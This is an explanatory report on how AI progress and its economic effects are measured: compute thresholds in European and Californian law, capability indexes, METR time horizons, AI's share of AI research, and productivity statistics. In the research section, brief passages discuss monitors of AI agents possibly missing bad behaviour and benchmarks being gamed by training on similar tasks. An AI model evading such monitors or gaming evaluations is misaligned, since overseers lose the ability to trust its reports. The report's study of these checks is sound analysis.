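The model in the worked example, at 6×10²⁵ operations, is at six times the European threshold and 60% of the Californian one. Its developer would have to treat it as a systemic risk in Europe, or argue that it was not, while in California it would not count as a frontier model. Another 4×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning would bring it up to the Californian threshold, but an outsider might never know whether this had happened. Even an estimate with Epoch's best confidence grade would run from 2×10²⁵ to 1.8×10²⁶, a range that is entirely above the European threshold but includes the Californian one. At fivefold yearly growth, frontier training compute rises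 from the European threshold to the Californian one in about 17 months.

### Where compute and effects come apart

Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less compute. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) estimates that the compute needed falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. When a model outperforms others trained with much more compute, it is a warning sign that training compute is a poor guide to capability. DeepSeek v3, from a Chinese company, was the best open model of its kind when it appeared, but it was trained with a tenth of the compute of the next best, Meta's Llama 3. A legal compute threshold set between the two would have applied to Llama 3 but not to the more capable DeepSeek v3.

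Reinforcement learning makes total training compute harder to estimate. The formula of six operations per parameter per token works for training on a fixed body of text, whose size a developer may publish. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own text, so the compute depends on how many attempts it makes and how long they are. The developer can count these operations and include them in the total, as California requires, but an outsider who knows only the model's size and its original training data will underestimate the total.

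Neither law's line covers the computing a model does when it is used. A reasoning model can often do better on a hard problem by working on it for longer, with no change in its training. Capability can therefore speed up while training compute stays on its old trend, as seems to have happened after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning, while Epoch still describes training compute since 2020 with a single growth rate. Counting every chip in the world would not fully solve the problem either. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

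When developers don't disclose training compute, estimates have wide error ranges and sources can contradict each other. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is several orders of magnitude above the current generation of models. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ operations, five times the threshold. Epoch is much more likely to be right, because even if its estimate were ten times too high, the threshold would be only twice Grok 4's total. But Epoch's summary of key findings still lists Grok 4, a model from July 2025, as the largest known training run. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, someone should have passed 2×10²⁷ by the summer of 2026. Growth may have slowed, or companies may have stopped publishing enough for anyone to tell. The summary may also be out of date, since its figure for the largest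 data centre is less than half the one on Epoch's dashboard.

A complete list of finished models would still leave out a lot of computing. According to Epoch's reading of press reports, most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users. Those experiments could matter more than any single model to a risk body that wants to know how fast a company's research is moving.

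Training compute also does not show who uses a model or for what. It helps to predict electricity use, and so some of the costs that data centres impose on their neighbours. But two models trained with the same amount of compute can have very different effects if 50 researchers use one inside a company and a billion people ask the other for medical advice. The figure does not change after training ends, even if a hospital adopts the model or a criminal gang finds a way around its safeguards. Powerful capabilities also spread beyond the developers who first paid for them. Epoch found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

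### What can be known before a model exists

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept all of this and reply that no other measure is available so early. Nobody can benchmark a model or count its users before it exists, but its developer has to plan the compute in advance to book the chips. Both laws use this advance planning. California's definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only started training, if it intends to cross the threshold. In Europe, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of reasonably foreseeing that they will reach the threshold, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*.

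California has also written this reasoning into its rules for updating the definition. California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* says the criteria the department must consider include whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does very well on the first two. It does less well on outside verification, as the disagreement over Grok 4 shows, although an inspector with access to a company's records could settle the question quickly.

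The reply succeeds only if regulators use a threshold just to decide which developers must test their models and report the results. Training compute doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a model below the threshold isn't necessarily safe.

A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. The largest training runs grow about fivefold a year, so the threshold soon covers models far behind the frontier. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so abilities that once required compute above the threshold soon become possible below it. A government that wants to cover only the most advanced developers should therefore keep raising the threshold, while one that worries about a particular dangerous ability should keep lowering it. The European Commission can amend its threshold to reflect better algorithms and more efficient hardware. California's technology department must make its first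 recommendations by 1 January 2027 and is instructed to keep the definition aimed at the frontier, which points towards a higher threshold. Yet the same law includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that the state may then need further legislation.

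## Measuring what AI systems can do

Once a model exists, people can test its abilities directly instead of estimating them from the computing used to train it. They mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but models soon score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to measure further progress. CORE-Bench, for example, gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly reached the maximum score fifteen months later. A headline indicator has to stay useful for longer than that, so it needs either a way to link results from old and new tests or a unit with no upper limit.

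### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles a technique from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B show how the two models compare, and that comparison shows how hard A is relative to C.

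Epoch AI estimates a capability for each model. For each benchmark it estimates a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. The formula is a logistic curve:

Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer adjusts each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one at 150 should score 73% and one at 160 should score 88%.

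The formula uses only the difference between a model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty value would not change its predictions. Doubling all of those values and halving every slope would not change them either. The scale therefore has no natural zero or unit, and Epoch had to choose two fixed points. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

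Claude Fable 5 scored 161 on the Epoch index in June 2026, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Its 11-point lead over GPT-5 is a little over half of GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Fable 5's score is 24% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but this doesn't mean it is 24% more capable. On the benchmark in the example, any gain of 10 points multiplies the odds of success by 2.7. Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert an index value into expected scores on each benchmark.

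The index is most useful for judging whether progress is speeding up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the history of four capability measures and checked which curve best predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models. But 10 points at the top of a scale may not bring the same gain in usefulness as 10 points lower down, so practical value could accelerate while the index rises steadily, or the reverse.

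A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong and where it is weak. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of the six met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tried to rate AI against human abilities instead. Its AI Capability Indicators, launched in 2025, cover nine areas, including language, creativity, social interaction and handling objects. Each area has five levels, described in words, and the fifth corresponds to full human ability. A labour ministry can compare these levels with what a job requires, which it can't do with ECI points. However, the ratings depend on expert judgement, and five levels are too coarse to show progress from one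 year to the next. The first ratings, mostly at levels 2 and 3, described systems from late 2024, so they are badly out of date.

### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses a much finer human scale, working time. METR first timed people with the relevant expertise on each task, then had AI agents attempt the same tasks (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025). It then fitted a logistic curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

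METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate *p*:

Horizon at *p* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The table shows two imaginary agents that both have a 50% horizon of eight hours.

| Time a person needs | Agent A succeeds (β = 1) | Agent B succeeds (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 80% |
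| 2 hours | 80% | 67% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% | 33% |

The usual headline figure is the same for agents A and B, but A's 80% horizon is two hours and B's is 30 minutes. An employer who needs reliable work on short tasks should prefer A. The hours in a horizon measure how long a task would take a person, and the agent may finish it much faster. An eight-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can work alone for eight hours, a misreading that METR (2026) has tried to correct.

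Time horizons have grown quickly. METR put the long-run doubling time at 196 days in its January revision, but horizons had risen about sixfold in the previous nine months, which means doubling every three and a half months. The measure has become much less precise because the best agents now succeed at most of METR's tasks.

Suppose an agent attempts ten 16-hour tasks, the longest available, and completes seven. With β fixed at 1, its estimated 50% horizon is 37 hours, more than twice the length of any task it tried. Completing one more task would raise the estimate by 27 hours, to 64, and completing one fewer would lower it by 13 hours, to 24.

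Real estimates have the same problem. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long a person would need for them. As of August 2026, METR's results page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was still informative. In January, when the record was about five hours, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, and by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

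Having few tasks also makes the measure easier to game. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range that the leading models of 2025 had reached, and that the topics of these tasks were public. A developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update from METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks are only a temporary remedy. If horizons double every four months, making the longest task ten times longer keeps the measure usable for about 13 more months, and timing a person on a task of several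 weeks costs several weeks' wages.

Models also did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The time horizon comes mostly from software tasks that a computer can check, so it probably overstates how well agents do work that requires judgement.

It is hard to tell how large the overstatement might be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from OpenAI and Google about their own research work with time horizons that he and others had extrapolated from ECI scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons, but even a tenth of it would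 matter to someone planning a workforce around the headline number.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 real freelance projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth $144,000 in total or $600 on average, according to The Decoder. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built the index with the company Scale Labs. The center's evaluators compare each AI result with the work of a paid professional. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

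When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026, and Anthropic's November announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 gives 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Part of the rise up to mid-2026 came from better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use files and programs. With 240 projects, the margin of error at 41% is about six percentage points. The rise since 2025 is far too large to be chance, but chance could explain a gap of two or three points between rival models.

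An agent that completes nine tenths of a project and fails at the rest gets no credit, so the index could stay near zero while agents were already doing useful parts of jobs, then rise sharply as they learned to finish. But even a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* Much of a designer's job, for instance, is finding out what the client wants, which the projects in the index already specify.

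### AI's share of AI research

None of these indexes measures how much AI speeds up the development of better AI, which matters most to a body concerned with risk. Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show this and that the evidence has to come from inside companies. CSET notes that such evidence has so far depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases.

Chan and colleagues propose measuring the capital share of spending on AI research, which is the fraction spent on things like computing rather than on people. If a company moves from spending $6 on computing for every $4 on staff to $8 for every $2, AI may be taking over researchers' work. The same shift would occur if the company simply ran larger training runs, and training compute has been growing about fivefold a year. The capital share is therefore more useful alongside their other metrics, such as how researchers divide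 their time. Chan and colleagues also want to know whether automation speeds up work on capabilities more than work on safety.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers the share of research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It puts the share of work that Claude leads at 26%, up from less than 1% in February.

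*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader assigned each category a level from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy, with AL4 meaning that AI leads the work. None of the work reached AL5, but AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

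Anthropic's own models did both the investigating and the grading. They might overrate AI's contribution, or miss help that left no written trace. Outside experts could test for this by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. The rapid rise from below 1% may also reflect only a modest improvement, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4, and much of the work may have been just below that level in February.

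The share of research work that AI does also differs from the resulting gain in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and left the rest unchanged, research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people still have to supervise it.

The oversight figures are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's live monitoring blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August. Later checks flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people reviewed about 50. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad behaviour. To tell which, independent testers need to plant bad behaviour and count how much the monitor catches.

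### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the pace of research more directly. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

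| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's version of the ECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same method with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, so its values are not comparable with Epoch's. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to public benchmarks than its rivals' are.

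METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, but that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. Its staff, not Claude, made the final judgement.

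Outsiders can check little of the argument. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and saw only the public version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. The estimate of 1.9 therefore has some public support, but readers have to take the 80% on trust.

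The uncertainty matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause of the speedup. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with either view. Anyone who ties a rule to such an indicator should decide in advance whether the central estimate is enough to trigger it. That estimate should be enough for a risk body's first, limited steps, since waiting until the whole interval is above 2 could take too long.

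Cotra also estimates how much faster researchers must be working. Progress in capability comes from more computing and better algorithms. If each used to supply half of that progress, doubling its rate while computing grows as before requires algorithms to improve three times as fast. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times for a range of two to three. She raises her estimate to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

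Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weak confirmation. METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic staff for its small sample and framing, and has found that people are poor at judging such gains. The square depends entirely on assuming that labour and computing matter equally.

Experiments could replace some of these assumptions. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and it doesn't measure the speed-up over working without AI. Repeating it with each new model would still give a clearer series than staff surveys do.

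### From ability to use

A capability score doesn't show whether anyone uses the ability. The best agent matches a professional on 41% of the freelance projects, but a client can't know in advance which ones. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $600 from a freelancer, and tries AI first on each one. If the AI costs almost nothing and checking each result costs $100, the client spends $10,000 on checks and $35,400 on freelancers for the 59 failures, saving about a quarter. If each check costs $250, the saving disappears. The client's decision depends as much on the cost of checking as on the agent's score, and no capability index includes that cost.

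Knowing how much people use AI is not enough to determine its effects either. Programmers can use it to write much more code without releasing much more finished software. When a model improves at finding security flaws, its score rises by the same amount whether defenders use it to repair hospital systems or criminals use it to break into them.

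## Measuring effects on output and productivity

If machines could replace most human labour, the change would eventually appear in ordinary economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) proposed six tests, based on such statistics, of whether progress in computing and AI is about to make economic growth rise rapidly.

### Nordhaus's six tests

The first test is how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% fall in the cost of capital relative to wages leads firms to use 2% more capital per worker. When the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are called gross substitutes, and cheaper capital takes a growing share of what firms spend. When it is below 1, human work limits output and takes a growing share instead.

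A standard formula shows how much depends on this number:

Output = (⅓ × capital^ρ + ⅔ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Suppose capital and labour both start at 1, so capital earns a third of all income. Capital, including AI, then becomes 100 times as plentiful while the workforce stays the same. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, ρ is zero and the formula becomes capital^⅓ × labour^⅔.)

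| Elasticity | Output multiplies by | Capital share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 16 | 83% |

Extra capital could raise output by at most half if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, labour matters less and less, and adding capital alone can eventually sustain growth.

The other five tests look for signs that this is happening.

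| Test | Why it would point to a singularity |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth is rising | A singularity is an acceleration, so steady growth, however fast, is not enough |
| The capital share is rising | As machines do more of the work, their owners receive more of the income |
| Capital is rising relative to output | Growth that depends on piling up machines needs more and more of them |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | These are the machines that are supposed to be replacing labour |
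| More productivity growth is going unmeasured | The gains might take forms that standard accounts leave out |

Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". He published this almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so it describes an economy with very little generative AI.

The first test may also be less decisive than it looks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models firms that automate tasks using data they gather as they produce. Output becomes unbounded in a finite time, as in Nordhaus's theory, but the paper lists his assumption of gross substitutes as a substantial difference between the two models. If the paper is right, a low elasticity today would not rule out runaway growth.

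### How Stanford's tracker works

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab based its 12 indicators for the United States on Nordhaus's approach. It launched them in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker, which it soon renamed the Transformation Tracker. The lab kept three of Nordhaus's tests, which cover productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital.

It dropped the elasticity because timely estimates are hard to produce and interpret, and unmeasured productivity growth because nobody publishes a regular series. It has a more fundamental objection to the ratio of capital to output, which could rise or fall during a singularity and is therefore a weak test for one. In the last row of the elasticity table, capital grows 100-fold and output 16-fold, so the ratio rises about sixfold. But if each machine also becomes far more productive, output could outgrow capital and the ratio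 would fall.

The additions include output growth, interest rates, energy use and a less familiar measure, the share of spending on a product that ultimately goes to capital. Part of each dollar spent pays the manufacturer's workers, part goes to the owners of its machines, and the rest goes to suppliers, who divide it in the same way. Adding up the capital owners' portions along the whole supply chain gives capital's total share. If that share reached 100%, machines would be making both the product and the machines that make it, with no human labour at any stage.

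The tracker then sorts each indicator into one of four categories by the following steps.

1. Researchers transform the data so that a rise always points towards transformation. They convert a share *s* to ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which has no upper or lower limit.
2. They fit a straight-line trend to the years up to 2019, typically starting in 1997. The model allows for the fact that a high year tends to follow another high year.
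3. They use the model to simulate many alternative histories and refit the trend to each one, since the real trend line is itself only an estimate.
4. From each refitted model they simulate the years after 2019. They centre these simulations on the trend's value in 2010 and hold it flat instead of extending the trend.
5. They compare the average of the last year's real data with the simulated range.

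A result at or below the 20th percentile of the range counts as contradictory evidence. A result at or above the 80th but below the 95th counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th counts as strong evidence. Results between the 20th and 80th are neutral. Averaging over a year prevents one odd quarter from changing the result, but it delays the signal. If quarterly productivity growth jumped from 2% to 6%, the average would reach only 3% after the first quarter.

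### What the readings mean

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's launch note, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), reported seven neutral readings, three mild and two strong as of May. In the 1 July update, the reading for real interest rates moved from neutral to mild.

| Reading on 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
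| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy consumption; capital's supply-chain share in electronics; the highest such share in any industry |
| Contradictory | None |

The two strong readings are weaker evidence than the label suggests, because step 4 uses a flat line. For example, a share might stand at 35% on its fitted trend in 2010 and rise by 0.2 percentage points every year, reaching 38.2% in 2026. If the 95th percentile of the simulated range around 35% is 37%, the reading is strong, even though the share has been rising at the same rate since long before ChatGPT. If the researchers had extended the trend to 2026, the same value would be in the middle of the range and the reading would be neutral.

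The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. Generative AI did not cause the rise in the capital share in the 2000s.

The Lab chose the flat line because it counts the persistence of a trend as evidence. This is reasonable for Nordhaus's original question, since if computers have been slowly replacing labour since the 1990s, a test that treated the existing trend as normal would never detect it. But anyone who wants to know whether recent AI has changed anything needs a comparison with the old trend extended to today. The Lab could publish both comparisons with almost no extra work.

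Chance is a weaker explanation for the two strong readings than the old trends, which account for both without it. If nothing had changed and the statistical model were right, each indicator would have a 5% chance of a strong reading, so 12 indicators would produce 0.6 strong readings on average. Two or more would appear about 12% of the time if the indicators were independent. But several measure the same stock of software, and related indicators tend to reach extreme values together, which makes two strong readings by chance more likely.

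Chip prices complicate the mild reading for computing equipment. The tracker values equipment at current cost, so more expensive chips can raise the share even if firms install no more of them. The share also fell until 2015 and has since returned only to its early-2000s level.

The neutral readings deserve at least as much attention. Capital's share of the electronics supply chain is flat or falling slightly, though machines that build machines should show up there first. TFP growth shows no break from recent levels. These readings do not rule out an ordinary boom. Digital technology nearly doubled American productivity growth in the late 1990s, to 2.5% (Coyle 2025, *Measuring AI's economic impact*). The tracker's baseline for normal variation includes much of that boom, so a repeat might well count as neutral. A central bank would care about a boom of that size, even though it would fall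 far short of a singularity.

### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. It raises productivity when people use it to produce more with the same effort. Company spending on data centres also adds to output straight away, and can do so even if productivity does not rise.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, that investment in data centres and their equipment had surged, but AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small. Although productivity growth has picked up in recent years, they attribute this mostly to factors that predate generative AI. They still consider large and persistent productivity effects likely in the future.

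Prices have responded to AI faster than productivity has. Memory chips, other inputs to data centres, and software have all become more expensive. These increases have been large enough to raise headline inflation. The boom in data-centre construction is adding to demand before AI has added much to supply.

AI investment adds less to GDP than the sums companies announce, because GDP counts only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $1 billion on an American data centre, including $700 million on imported servers, investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $700 million, and GDP rises by $300 million. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, estimated that AI-related spending contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026. Imports offset much of that contribution when they rose sharply, so the net effect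 varied considerably from quarter to quarter.

These estimates also depend on what counts as AI. The official figure for computer investment includes ordinary office machines. One way to separate out AI is to extend the trend from before 2023 and count any investment above it as AI, but Soto and colleagues warn that this becomes less reliable over time as other changes affect the trend.

The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker in the information sector grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy. The sector was already growing faster, at an average of 7.7% a year since 2010 against 1.2%, so its latest growth was about six percentage points above its own average. Because the sector produced 5% of national output, those six points would add about 0.3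 points to national growth.

The sector includes data centres as well as publishers, broadcasters and telecoms companies. Data centres need few workers for the output they produce, so opening more of them raises the sector's output per worker even if productivity in the rest of the sector stays the same. Some of the 13.7% may therefore come from selling computing power to AI companies rather than from using AI to work better. The St. Louis Fed says only that early productivity gains from AI seem possible, and the figure doesn't support a much stronger claim.

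Soto and colleagues compared productivity growth across industries grouped by how much of their work AI could affect. The high-exposure group includes information, finance and professional services, while the low-exposure group includes construction, transport and hospitality. Productivity has grown faster in the high-exposure group, but this pattern has been fairly consistent over time, so AI doesn't appear to have changed it yet.

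The first estimate of AI's effect is the change in the growth gap between industries exposed to AI and other industries. If exposed industries used to grow one percentage point faster than the others and now grow 1.5 points faster, the estimate is 0.5 points, not 1.5. This measure is better than total productivity growth at separating AI from other causes, such as a recovery that lifts every industry. But it would miss any gains that AI spread evenly across the economy, and it could include the effects of other causes that affect only the exposed industries.

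### Why activity is not output

In experiments, AI regularly makes people faster at particular tasks. Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains may not appear in national figures because a firm's bottleneck can lie elsewhere in its production process.

Software is the clearest case. In a study that MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

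An example shows how the first two figures can both be true. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, with 36 spent writing code and 64 spent deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and fixing. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (an increase of 180%), the coding takes about 13 hours and the whole release takes 77, so the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if coding took no time at all, the other 64 hours would limit the increase to 56%. These hours are invented to fit the study's results, but a similar limit applies to any job with a large part that AI doesn't speed up.

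The downloads suggest that more of the gain is lost between releasing a program and users getting value from it. Nordhaus made a similar point about computing, which people put to less valuable uses as it gets cheaper. When a program takes a week instead of a month to build, developers will release some that would not have been worth a month's work. An indicator based on lines of code, or even on finished programs, would count these the same as more valuable programs.

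In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found that measured productivity gains lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. A better product takes time to bring in revenue, so the executives could be noticing real gains before they appear in the accounts. They could also be overestimating a tool their firms have paid for, and the survey can't show which explanation is right.

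### What national accounts leave out

National accounts record what people pay for. If someone stops paying an accountant $200 to prepare a tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, GDP falls by $200, although the person has the same tax return and $200 to spend on something else.

The accounts also misclassify much of what firms spend on AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* explains that they treat most spending on curating data, building internal tests and redesigning work as a running cost, even though it will pay off for years. Suppose a firm of 100 people normally produces 100 units of output. For one year, ten of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm's data and procedures around AI. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 do their normal work and produce 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28% that year, but it is only 15% higher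 than at the start. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

The J-curve makes it harder to settle a long-running disagreement about how much AI will raise productivity. The economist Daron Acemoglu argued in 2024 that very large gains were hard to derive from the kinds of task that AI models were then meant to perform (Wells, 2026, *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*). Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Weak productivity growth today is consistent with both Acemoglu's view and the early part of a J-curve. Firm-level data could help to distinguish between them. If the J-curve is the explanation, productivity should by now be growing faster at firms that reorganised early than at similar firms that did not. If it isn't, the J-curve becomes a less convincing explanation each year. Acemoglu's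 argument is also open to question, because the models of 2026 can do much more than those he considered.

Another error comes from adjusting for prices. To find real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index, so they have to decide how much of a price change reflects better quality. If a software subscription rises from $10 to $11 when the seller adds AI features that users value at $3, a statistician who treats it as the same product records 10% inflation and no extra output, while one who adjusts for quality records a fall in price. Carollo and colleagues think added AI features may explain part of the recent rise in software prices. If so, official figures may be overstating inflation and understating output.

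Statistics can also include AI's contribution to output without identifying it. If an insurer uses a model to process claims, any gain appears in the figures for the insurance industry or its customers but isn't attributed to AI.

Finally, the figures change after publication. American statisticians release a first estimate of GDP about a month after each quarter and keep revising it for years as fuller records arrive. Revisions affect productivity growth especially strongly because it is a small difference between two larger estimates. If hours worked rise by 1% and a revision raises output growth from 2.5% to 3%, productivity growth goes from about 1.5% to 2%, an increase of a third. Coyle also points out that steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official statistics.

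### Proposed remedies

Statisticians have not yet agreed on how much economic statistics need to change to measure AI's effects. *Early Estimates of AI’s Economic Impact*, a summary of research at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, asks whether AI requires a fundamental change or just better data on particular areas.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) is taking a fairly cautious approach to measuring AI in Britain's economy. *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, revised in September 2026, proposes gathering AI-related activity from across the national accounts into one place while keeping to the accounts' core principles. Britain's GDP figures follow international rules from 2008 that don't mention AI, though a 2025 update covers it. The ONS has identified the product categories relevant to AI but has not yet resolved how to define AI or where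 its output belongs. If a British firm uses an American company's model on servers in Ireland, for example, statisticians must decide which country produced the service. The account should eventually show how much Britain spends on AI and produces with it, but it will not by itself show what would have happened without AI.

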